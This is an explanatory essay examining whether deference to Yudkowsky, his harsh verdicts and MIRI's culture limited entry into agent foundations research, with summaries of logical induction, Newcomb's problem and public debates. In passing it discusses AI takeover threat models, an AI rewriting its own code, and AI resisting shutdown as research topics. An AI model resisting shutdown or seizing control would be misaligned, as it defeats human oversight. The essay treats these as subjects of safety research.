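# Did the culture around MIRI keep outsiders out of agent foundations?

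## Agent foundations, MIRI and the claim that its community was closed

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of ideal reasoning agents, intended to help make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions to reach goals. Researchers ask how an agent should treat facts it has had no time to work out, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and whether it would keep its goals after rewriting its own code. The work started at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, among readers of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and few people have ever pursued it. One explanation is that the community around MIRI put newcomers off through deference to Yudkowsky, his harsh verdicts on other people's research, a private vocabulary, hiring through personal networks, secrecy,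 and a working culture that some former staff describe as harmful.

MIRI (2017) published its researcher Scott Garrabrant's division of the subject into four problems. The first, decision theory, is a problem because textbook models place the agent outside its environment. An agent inside the world it acts on has no clean boundary with it, which makes it hard to define what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Work on world-models concerns how a system can represent the world and itself when it is smaller than the world and cannot deduce everything that follows from what it knows. "Subagent avoidance" means keeping a system from giving rise to internal processes with goals of their own. "Robust delegation" is the problem of handing a task to another agent, such as an AI system or a successor to one, and being right to trust it. Newer groups have added questions closer to present-day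 systems. Alex Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, asks in *My research agenda in agent foundations* how one could tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent.

### Logical induction

The field's best-known result concerns probabilities for unproved mathematics. Most number theorists believe the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, though nobody has proved it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of belief, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, so a reasoner who obeyed its rules would already know every theorem. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need a standard for good guesses about statements they could settle in principle but have not yet settled.

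MIRI's researchers proposed such a standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the algorithm posts a price for the share, P_n(φ), which is its probability for φ, so 50 cents means 50%. Traders may buy or sell at that price. Over time, a theorem-prover settles more sentences. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trading strategy can earn unlimited profits from its prices. This covers only strategies that run in polynomial time (the computing they need grows no faster than a fixed power of the input) and have finite risk tolerance, which caps what they can lose.

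An example shows why this forces sensible guesses. Suppose each statement in a series says that some far-out digit of pi is a 7, each is too hard to check on the day it comes up, and the price stays at 50 cents. A trader can sell a share of each, at a pace that keeps its unsettled bets within its limit. If the digits behave like random ones, it collects 50 cents a share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share and no limit on the total. Such a profit is impossible against a logical inductor, so its prices for these digits have to drift towards 10 cents. By similar reasoning, its prices come to reflect patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before anyone could check the individual statements. The algorithm also arrives at accurate probabilities for claims about its own current probabilities, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

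None of this research helps anyone build an AI product. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote that machine-learning researchers have no practical use for logical induction and that practical use was never its purpose. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. MIRI calls this kind of research "deconfusion" because it produces clearer concepts rather than a usable system or method. An outsider who judges research by what it lets people build will see little in it, regardless of how the researchers behave.

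### MIRI and the circle around it

Yudkowsky first reached a large audience with the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI that he later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essays are hosted on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded. The rationalist community formed around the essays and the site, and its hub is in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, runs workshops that teach habits of thought from the same tradition. CFAR and MIRI shared some staff. In 2018, Anna Salamon was president of CFAR, sat on MIRI's board and helped run some of MIRI's recruiting events.

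Agent foundations takes its name from MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, from 2014. In 2017 MIRI continued this work but also started a second line of research, built around software experiments, and began hiring engineers. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results internal by default. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

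### How many people work on it

The best early figure for the size of the field is a hiring target at MIRI, which employed a large share of the people in it. In December 2017 MIRI disclosed that its earlier plan had been to grow slowly and then hold steady at around 13 to 17 research staff. It had not yet reached that level, and not everyone on the research staff worked on agent foundations. A larger number of people came for short stays. In the summer of 2018 MIRI took six interns and 30 summer fellows, in programmes that Soares recommended to mathematically minded people aiming at agent foundations.

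For recent years the fullest source is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by the research firm Arb Research. It measures effort in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two people working half-time count as one. The entry for agent foundations names eight people and has no FTE figure. Three neighbouring entries do have one:

- tiling agents, the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals: 1 to 10;
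- natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds could come to share concepts: 1 to 10;
- the learning-theoretic agenda of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, which seeks a mathematical theory covering both humans and AI systems: 3.

The three entries add up to between 5 and 23 people, but that range is unreliable because it counts some people twice. Abram Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Sam Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. For comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting existing models by training on their outputs.

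These estimates are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and warns that it mostly captures work that already fits into a paper. It could therefore easily miss speculative theory, and it had no access to private theory. The entries also depend on people correcting them, as Altair did for his own group's section in the comments on the 2024 edition. A LessWrong writer observed in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* that commenters on one of Altair's essays disagreed about what agent foundations covers. The example topics in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) include Bayesian inference, which would include much of academic statistics.

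A reasonable guess from all this is that the field had ten to thirty full-time researchers in 2017 and has ten to thirty now. The figures are too rough to show whether it grew or shrank. They also don't measure how many people arrive and leave, which is what the dispute is about, since a field of twenty could have had anywhere from twenty to a hundred entrants in a decade.

### The insularity claim as a causal claim

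The claim is that more people would have taken up agent foundations if the founding community had behaved differently. An entrant (someone from outside that community who starts research on the subject) must hear of the field, find it worth trying, get in, and stay. A cultural barrier would have to stop people at one of these steps, and what evidence is relevant depends on the step.

Vocabulary and publication habits mainly affect whether outsiders hear of the field. If these kept people away, academics in logic, decision theory and economics should be largely unaware of results close to their own work, and some should take an interest once a colleague restates those results in familiar terms. Secrecy affects both whether outsiders hear of the field and whether they can enter it, since they cannot show skill on problems that nobody will describe. If secrecy kept people out, outside collaboration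 should have dropped after November 2018.

Yudkowsky's verdicts would affect whether people tried to work in the field. The evidence would be people who considered the field, or a line of work within it, and gave it up because of what he had written. Deference to him could have drawn people in as well as kept them out, since those who took his word for it would have entered agent foundations while he recommended it. If deference mattered, entry should rise and fall with his stated opinion, and entrants should cluster on the problems he favours.

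If recruitment through personal networks kept outsiders from getting in, we would expect the people hired to have had ties to the community beforehand. We would also expect that equally able people without such ties applied and failed, or never learned that they could apply. The working culture could also have kept people from staying, in which case we would expect some to have left because of the culture, said so, and not continued the same research elsewhere.

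Several explanations of the field's size have nothing to do with culture but predict some of the same things. One is the nature of the work. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair writes that he is trying to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical means, and he thinks this is one reason many people do not "get" the field. The work may not satisfy mathematicians who want theorems for their own sake or scientists who want experiments. Soares wrote that before the 2017 change MIRI knew how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual breed of mathematician, and that it had required an extremely close fit in research taste. A requirement like that keeps a group small however welcoming its members are. The cultural and intellectual explanations are hardest to separate here, because "research taste" may mean a feel for which problems matter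 or thinking like the people already there.

Another explanation is that nobody tried to make the field big. The plan was for 13 to 17 staff, and by 2018 Soares was writing that MIRI aimed to make research progress, not to build the field, which he thought others were already doing. Funding was also low. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists $60,000 in publicly announced funding over 2023 and 2024 for Altair's group of two FTEs, and $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, with three. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with a broad programme, had $9.8 million for somewhere between 10 and 50. The two theory groups therefore had at most $41,000 per FTE, and the Center had at least $196,000. Undisclosed grants could change the ratio. Still, the funding alone would have given people good reason to hesitate before leaving a job for agent foundations, whatever the community's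 culture.

Showing that MIRI's culture had some feature doesn't show that the feature kept people out. In 2018, Soares recommended several ways to understand MIRI's outlook: the Sequences, Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, CFAR workshops, or time spent with people in or near MIRI. He added that many who come across MIRI's writing find it "weird/silly/wrong" and never change their minds, while others come round after months or years. This is good evidence that people came to MIRI's way of thinking through its community, but not that fewer people entered the field as a result. The novel and the essays brought in readers who would never have opened a paper on mathematical logic, and they may have driven off others who would have. The claim depends on the difference in size between these two groups, and nobody has measured either.

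Staff turnover is similarly hard to interpret. MIRI reported that higher turnover among its researchers in 2017 left it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for, but it did not explain the turnover. A harmful working culture could have caused it, but so could a change of research direction or a few good offers from elsewhere.

### What evidence exists

Most of the evidence comes from first-person posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, written mainly by people who worked at MIRI, attended its events or lived among its staff. These accounts can show that something happened, and sometimes why one person left, but not how often such things happened. They also cover the later steps of entry far better than the earlier ones, because someone who quits in distress may write about it, but a logician who never heard of the field won't.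 Accounts of leaving therefore outnumber accounts of never joining, although the people who never joined could easily be the larger group.

MIRI's own announcements are the other main source. They are partisan, since many also ask for donations or job applications, but their concessions are credible. Soares, for example, defended the 2018 policy while admitting that it would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. That was a forecast, though, which is weaker evidence than a count of the people who stayed away afterwards.

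The few available counts are hiring targets, workshop and fellowship numbers, and the FTE estimates. A list of applicants with their prior ties to the community would be far more useful, as would a survey of people who looked at agent foundations and chose something else. There is no controlled comparison, which would need two similar groups of potential entrants, only one of them exposed to the culture around MIRI. The closest substitute is to compare MIRI with groups that did related research and recruited in other ways. Those groups also differed from MIRI in funding, decade and often subject, so a difference in how many people they drew cannot be attributed to culture alone.

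## Deference to Yudkowsky in choosing what to work on

Newcomers to any research field have to rely on others to tell them which problems matter. In an established science, they get this advice from textbooks, supervisors and referees, and the advice often conflicts. Agent foundations had few such sources in its early years, and many newcomers had first learned about the dangers of AI from Yudkowsky, so it was natural for them to adopt his choice of problems too.

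Deferring to Yudkowsky means adopting his judgment without checking his reasons. This could keep outsiders away even if everyone treated them kindly. Suppose a newcomer starts on a problem because Yudkowsky thinks it is important, then learns the arguments for it and gives those as the reason. An outsider who finds a flaw in the arguments expects the newcomer to reconsider, but the newcomer carries on, because the arguments were never the real reason for working on the problem. After the outsider meets several more people who give the same arguments and won't change their minds, debating them seems pointless.

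### Why one researcher worked on decision theory

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, describes his own deference to Yudkowsky in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked him around 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would say that understanding it better would show what sorts of agents are possible, that this would help to explain "reflective stability", and that researchers could then work out how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that the subject seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He still thinks his original answer is true and useful, but it wasn't his main reason.

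Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, illustrates the subject of the longer answer. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, recommends taking both, since your choice can no longer change the contents. Yet people who take both average $11,000, and people who take only the closed box average $990,000.

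If an AI follows causal decision theory, can edit its own code, and learns that it will face such a predictor next week, it would do better to rewrite itself now into an agent that takes one box. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to rewrite itself in this way, and anyone who wants an AI to keep its goals would like to know which agents are stable. An outsider might reply that AI systems trained on data won't follow any decision rule tidy enough for this theory to describe. In 2016, that serious objection might have refuted the reason Benson-Tilsen stated without affecting his actual reason.

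Benson-Tilsen argues that such deference harms the group as a whole. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, the danger that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability or better across most tasks) kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky's preferences therefore, he says, had "founder effects" on the people who joined him. He tentatively suggests that one effect was that they put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

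When people copy one another's judgments, they are more likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose ten people are choosing what to work on, and each has a one-in-three chance of wrongly dismissing a useful approach. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten dismiss it is about 1 in 59,000. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is one in three. Copying also hides the problem from anyone who asks around. If one informed endorsement should double a listener's odds that a research topic is worthwhile, ten independent endorsements should multiply them by 1,024. Ten copies of one person's opinion should still only double the odds, but a listener who doesn't know about the copying will multiply them by 1,024.

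In a follow-up post, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen writes that he mentored many people new to the field through MIRI, CFAR and several AI safety training programmes. At workshops they would go from one "established expert" to another, himself included, asking what was important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", but says he never worked out how. He had, by his own account, taken his own direction largely from Yudkowsky.

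Benson-Tilsen has little to gain from the admission, so it is credible as a report of his own motives. But it is one man's recollection, written about nine years later in a post arguing for a change in how people talk. He writes that "we" deferred but doesn't say how many others he means or whether they would agree.

### Saying openly that one defers

Benson-Tilsen doesn't think people can stop deferring, because nobody can become an expert on more than a few of the questions that affect their life. Instead, he asks them to say when they are deferring. If researchers say "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a listener can check whether Yudkowsky does think X and argue with his reasons. Otherwise, he writes, critics have only "an amorphous unaccountable ooze" to argue with.

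*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends several habits for people who rely on someone else's judgment. When criticized, they can name the person they are relying on and invite the critic to debate that person instead. They can name the source of an idea whenever they repeat it, so that listeners don't count the same evidence twice. They can also separate what they have worked out from what they have borrowed. For example, someone might say that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks AI alignment is hard, but that they haven't tried it themselves. The listener then knows that the speaker's own contribution is a judgment about whose writing makes sense. People who defer should also say what would make them stop trusting the person they defer to, and keep checking whether that person deserves their trust.

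A commenter on the original post was unsure about this. The commenter wrote that when someone challenges a position you act on, it is healthy to offer the best arguments for it and see whether they survive, even if you hold the position for some other reason. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should usually give both the cause of their belief and the best argument for it.

If researchers said openly that they were deferring to Yudkowsky, outsiders who disagreed would know whom to argue with. This would help only if he had time to reply, and one founder cannot answer every critic of every view that others have taken from him. Candour could also repel people. According to the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, there were already concerns around MIRI in 2015 that it was a "cult". A mathematician considering a job there might have preferred hearing a debatable argument about reflective stability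 to learning that a future colleague had picked his subject because Yudkowsky had.

### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai is the computer scientist who first proposed updateless decision theory, one of the main ideas to come out of this research. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference* he disputed that Yudkowsky had been the best strategist at all, and listed what he considers his errors:

- Yudkowsky aimed for "technological victory" without enough concern that his example would inspire others to try for the same thing.
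- He thought a small team could win a race to build AGI while also carrying the extra burden of making it safe.
- He expected progress to come too fast for the difficulty of the problems, even on narrow ones he worked on himself. Wei Dai's example is decision theory, which he considers still far from solved some 16 years later.
- He still concentrates on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and gives too little attention to many others.

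Wei Dai also held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the excessive deference, because Yudkowsky wrote and spoke very confidently and did not explicitly push back when people deferred too much. These mistakes had seemed obvious to Wei Dai at the time, and he had written posts and comments against them. He therefore rejected the excuse that nobody can be an expert on everything, arguing that people who meant to spend a career on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first.

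Benson-Tilsen answered that each of the questions was hard enough to fill a career, and that he certainly could not have mastered them as "a kid" starting out. Wei Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young and had started from scratch, while his readers could build on his work. Dai thinks Yudkowsky explains the background to strategic problems well, but that people trusted his choice of strategy too much. Benson-Tilsen replied that Yudkowsky was the best strategist available and that people still deferred to him too much. He added that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

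Wei Dai then asked why Benson-Tilsen and others hadn't judged for themselves. He asked whether it had taken a rare mind to notice the mistakes, or whether Yudkowsky's reputation and confidence had blinded people to them. He also asked whether the cause was youth, a human wish to defer to someone, or a salary from an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question but off-topic. He accepted youth and human nature as causes but rejected the salary, saying that being paid made him feel more obliged not to defer. His post was itself a complaint about deference, and by then he had lost patience with what he saw as a misreading of it. He banned Wei Dai from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", a description he later withdrew as unfair.

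The exchange shows that Wei Dai could reject Yudkowsky's strategy, argue against it publicly on LessWrong, and still do important research in decision theory. Deference was therefore not required to enter the field, at least for someone who could produce original ideas and didn't need a job at MIRI. It is less clear that an average newcomer could have done the same. Most of the errors Wei Dai lists also concern strategy and don't bear directly on whether decision theory was a good problem to choose.

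### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's risk estimates

The case for working on agent foundations depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so people who defer to Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger also accept part of that case on trust. In 2022 he published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, responded to the essay's influence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

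Garfinkel's evidence is a set of predictions that he calls cherry-picked. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with modest computing power using some deep insights to build an AI that rewrote its own code. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also objects that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

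Another of Garfinkel's examples is closer to agent foundations. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. In 2016 Yudkowsky opened an introduction to AI risk with an argument of this type. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that such theorems imply little about how real AI systems will behave, partly because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can be arbitrarily strange. Garfinkel found this convincing, but after the discussion under his post he acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant something more defensible and wrote that he might drop the example.

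Garfinkel wrote that too much confidence in doom could make the community seem "irrational, cultish, or potentially even threatening", which could make it harder to recruit and keep people. He worried most about new members, who are likely to defer to famous figures and least likely to know how much the experts disagree.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly wrong. He argued that Yudkowsky had broken new ground on a very difficult subject, and that for anyone who does that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", whereas people who never make large claims have no failures to list. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but said people should discount his confidence and still take his way of seeing the problem seriously.

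Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research agenda, and that everyone else thinks them 10% likely. He halved Yudkowsky's figure to 45% for overconfidence, then gave it 30% of the weight and the others' figure 70%. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. By this calculation, even a large amount of deference only doubles the estimated value of funding Yudkowsky's work, which Ngo considered a small effect compared with the other uncertainties.

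Shah replied that projects shouldn't be compared this way, because people who disagree about AI can differ by factors of fifty or more over what is useful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give an ordinary selection of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would give it more than 50%. He also said that if the community doubled Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20%, it would send 20% of promising newcomers to MIRI's fellowships instead of 10%, and organisers might look for people who are good at mathematics rather than people who know machine learning. Shah's percentages are hypothetical, but his example describes how organisers who trust Yudkowsky could bring newcomers into agent foundations even if the newcomers have never heard of him.

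Ngo wanted more deference to Yudkowsky overall, but thought it should play a much smaller role in deciding what people work on than in deciding where money goes. He was most excited by people who act on strong views of their own. His position on careers is close to Wei Dai's, although Ngo rates Yudkowsky far higher as a thinker than Dai does.

Other commenters disagreed about how to count opinions. One argued that Nate Soares, who entered the field much later than Yudkowsky, had reached similar conclusions and should count as a second expert. Another replied that Soares's agreement was weak independent evidence, because MIRI probably wouldn't have made him its director if he had disagreed. The same commenter did know of a lot of disagreement at other levels of MIRI. Duncan Sabien, a writer from the rationalist community, has argued in another discussion that people who must defer should look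 at the balance of expert opinion on Yudkowsky. He thinks experts are fairly split, and that plenty of respected ones consider Yudkowsky worth listening to.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve. But he maintained that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views, and cited the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay with no significant new arguments. A critic answered that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words of argument, so readers had those to judge by as well as his reputation. Both explanations fit the reaction, and nobody surveyed the readers.

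### Two remarks inside the community

Benson-Tilsen describes choosing to defer to Yudkowsky. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, reports two occasions when other people seemed to expect deference.

On one of these occasions, Taylor doubted that AGI was coming soon. Someone in the community told her that to hold this opinion she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how well people, including oneself, reason. The remark makes a disagreement about timing depend on who is the better thinker, a comparison a junior researcher can only lose. It is also bad reasoning, since someone can have good evidence on one question without being the better thinker overall. Taylor later edited the post to say that Yudkowsky, and thinking in the style of the Sequences, would "aggressively disagree"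 with this way of judging opinions.

The other remark came from Anna Salamon. Taylor was then collaborating with Michael Vassar, who used to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including leaders at MIRI and CFAR. According to Taylor, Salamon said that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and that this was bad because the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were, and people would find it harder to act without one agreed leader in their heads. Taylor adds that years later Salamon gave a different explanation, that she had been worried about bias because Vassar was prompting people to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky and never to raise it. Taylor's impression at the time was that her main concern was coordination around a common leadership.

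Salamon's explanation is plausible, since a stream of criticism aimed at one person can mislead even if each item is fair. But Taylor remembers the wording in some detail, and she remembers it being about leadership. If she is right, a senior figure in the community treated private doubts about Yudkowsky as a practical problem for the group. Both remarks rest on Taylor's memory of events about four years earlier, and the person who made the first is anonymous. Readers disputed other parts of her post, and she reports in *Occupational Infohazards* that Yudkowsky was among those who found it misleading by omission about the causes of her mental health problems.

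Neither remark was about choosing a research problem or addressed to a would-be entrant, but they could have made independent-minded people less willing to stay. Taylor's background also shows why outsiders might overestimate deference. She had independently arrived at several of the ideas in the Sequences, including that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who meets ten MIRI researchers with the same opinion can't tell how many copied it and how many came to MIRI because they already held it.

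### Yudkowsky's own position

Yudkowsky has not asked for deference. The Sequences include essays on how groups slide into cults and on why an argument should count for more than the rank of the person making it. Garfinkel, who criticises Yudkowsky's record, notes that he has spent a huge amount of time setting out his views so others can evaluate them, and has often expressed concern about excessive deference. Taylor's edit to her post supports this from inside MIRI.

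This seems to conflict with Wei Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky did not explicitly push back. Both could be right if Yudkowsky warned against deference in general but seldom corrected individuals who deferred to him. His tone may also have undermined some of his advice. If he told readers to check every argument but sounded certain of his own, they might reasonably have concluded that his had already been checked.

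Some of Yudkowsky's writing, however, encourages readers to back the people in charge. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay about moderating online forums, argues that an egalitarian instinct to stop leaders from using their power kills online communities. Yudkowsky describes urging moderators on whether he liked them or not, and thinks a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving. The essay doesn't contradict his writing on deference, because removing disruptive posters is different from deciding which theory is true. But on LessWrong, Yudkowsky was both the founder and the leading thinker.

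Yudkowsky has also changed his mind in public. He writes in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, the Effective Altruism Forum's page of his comments, that he has sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he realized that making AI safe might be a problem in itself, and told the main funder, who had been supporting an organisation meant to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he declared that technical alignment research would not finish in time, and MIRI mostly shifted to warning the world. He would hardly have made these changes if he wanted loyalty to a doctrine, but they also show how much MIRI's mission depended on his opinion.

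### Whether deference made the field larger or smaller

Benson-Tilsen's admission is evidence that deference brought people into agent foundations. He worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did, and he later helped produce the field's best-known result. He thinks too many people followed Yudkowsky into technical research when some of them should have been campaigning, which is the opposite of the insularity claim that outsiders were kept out. If he is right, agent foundations would have had fewer researchers without deference.

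Deference to Yudkowsky can only recruit people who already trust him or take advice from someone who does. A philosopher who has studied Newcomb's problem for years and finds talk of extinction far-fetched has no more reason to join after hearing that Yudkowsky thinks the subject is urgent. Such a person would need to be persuaded by arguments, and people who hold their views for reasons other than those arguments are likely to present them unconvincingly. The philosopher might also find MIRI's choice of questions odd. Its interest in agents that rewrite their own code makes sense to someone who expects a powerful AI to do so, but to others it can seem an arbitrary topic within decision theory.

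There is little evidence that this deference put people off. Shah wrote that several machine-learning researchers had dismissed AI risk to him as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". They were reacting to Yudkowsky's ideas or manner rather than to his followers' deference, and most machine-learning researchers were unlikely to take up mathematical logic anyway. A newcomer who commented on Garfinkel's post had wondered why nobody challenged the confident predictions of doom, and had assumed that people deferred to Yudkowsky out of "reverence and fealty". One would expect deference to give outsiders that impression, but this newcomer stayed to read the arguments.

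Yudkowsky's change of mind in the early 2020s offers a rough test of deference. If most people worked on agent foundations because they trusted his judgment, many should have left when he announced that the research would not be finished in time. Some did stop, but MIRI also moved its money and jobs elsewhere, which would have driven people out whatever they believed. Others stayed or joined the field. The 2025 survey by Arb Research still lists people under agent foundations, and Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, was raising money in 2023 and 2024. These researchers can't be deferring to Yudkowsky about whether technical work is still worthwhile, although they may have followed him in choosing their problems years earlier.

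The survey's topics suggest that the narrowing has eased. Research on tiling agents goes back to Yudkowsky's work, but natural abstractions and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda came from other people. Researchers working on those two topics still share his premise that advanced AI is dangerous and that theory could help, so the field's problems have diversified more than its starting assumptions have.

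Deference to Yudkowsky probably drew in more researchers than it repelled while he was recommending the work, because the readers who trusted him were also the people most likely to hear of it. This conclusion rests largely on one admission and on the fact that nobody reports having stayed away because others deferred, but people who stayed away had little reason to write about it. Since the early 2020s, the same trust has probably discouraged people from entering the field, because a reader who takes Yudkowsky's word today will try to stop AGI from being built and has no reason to start on decision theory.

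## Yudkowsky's public verdicts on other people's research

In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky told a large audience that almost all research on AI alignment was useless, and that hiring talented people from other fields would not fix this. Someone considering the field might believe him and choose another career, or might disbelieve him but still avoid a field whose founder was likely to call their work worthless.

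### What he said in 2021 and early 2022

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (MIRI, November 2021) is the edited transcript of an online chat in which Yudkowsky took questions from mostly anonymous guests. One guest asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community. He answered that nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems, and that most of the field's work seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said people like projects that they know will succeed and produce a paper, which rules out real research from the start. He added that more money would not obviously help, because it would pay for more low-quality work.

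He made a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, though he thought all of those ideas were wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on why it is hard to make an AI accept being shut down, and some people at MIRI with useful notions, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilization. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, which is dangerous if the score is slightly wrong. A quantilizer instead picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of a range of actions that people consider fairly safe. No action is more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a random pick from the whole range, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great.

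Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people's research depends on how he expected AGI to arrive. He thought the first group to build it would have between three months and two years before others caught up, and would need to use its AGI in that time to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. An AI capable of this would produce plans too complicated for people to check, such as designs for molecular machines. The group would therefore have to know that the AI was trustworthy before acting on its plans, and methods that rely on people inspecting the results would fail. On this view, research that improves the behaviour of weaker systems achieves very little. One guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the guest probably expected AGI later than he did and thought alignment was easier. By his own account, his verdict should carry little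 weight with people who disagree with him on those two points.

The chat gave people considering the field little idea of what to do instead. When a guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he could, his first answer was "I don't know." He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, but they required a closed team of people he trusted.

Richard Ngo questioned him at greater length in conversations that September, which MIRI also published. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this underestimated how much different skills have in common, and compared Ngo's idea to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He told Ngo that his estimates were biased because he didn't know what proving theorems involves at a deeper level, and admitted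 that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone. A newcomer can do little with a criticism like that, though Yudkowsky was willing to debate Ngo over several days and in public.

In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people keep working however poor the prospects, and measure their contribution by how much it raises the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 therefore counts as much as doubling them from 1:2 to 2:2. This gives people a reason to work on a nearly hopeless problem, but many people choosing a career would want better prospects.

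### Why he doubted that outside talent would help

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues against hiring brilliant people from other fields to improve his own, which is small and has rich donors. He imagines paying $5 million each to "geniuses" with clear achievements elsewhere, and gives three reasons to expect little from them. They have succeeded where feedback quickly shows which results are good, and might do worse without it. They chose fields where others could easily recognise their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. They also probably lack the rare ability, which he considers essential, to notice fatal problems before anyone points them out.

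The point about feedback applies even to agent foundations, the most mathematical part of alignment. A number theorist who enters the field can check whether a proof is valid, but the proof can't show that the theorem will help make an AI safe. Nothing in number theory trains people to judge whether a theorem is relevant in that way.

Yudkowsky also worries that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad unless he evaluates it for them, which he does not have the stamina to do. At $5 million each, a billion dollars would pay for 200 people. Suppose two of them do valuable work, and reviewers approve 90% of valuable work but also 10% of worthless work. They would approve about 22 people, only two of whom would deserve it. This is roughly what Yudkowsky means when he says a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. But if 40 of the 200 did valuable work, the same reviewers would approve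 52 people, 36 of whom would deserve it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how rare the essential ability is, and he gives no figure.

He had more hope for large prizes paid after someone has done good work. Judges could wait until the value of the work was clearer, but would still need to recognise it. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, which is hard for an outsider with a job and a family.

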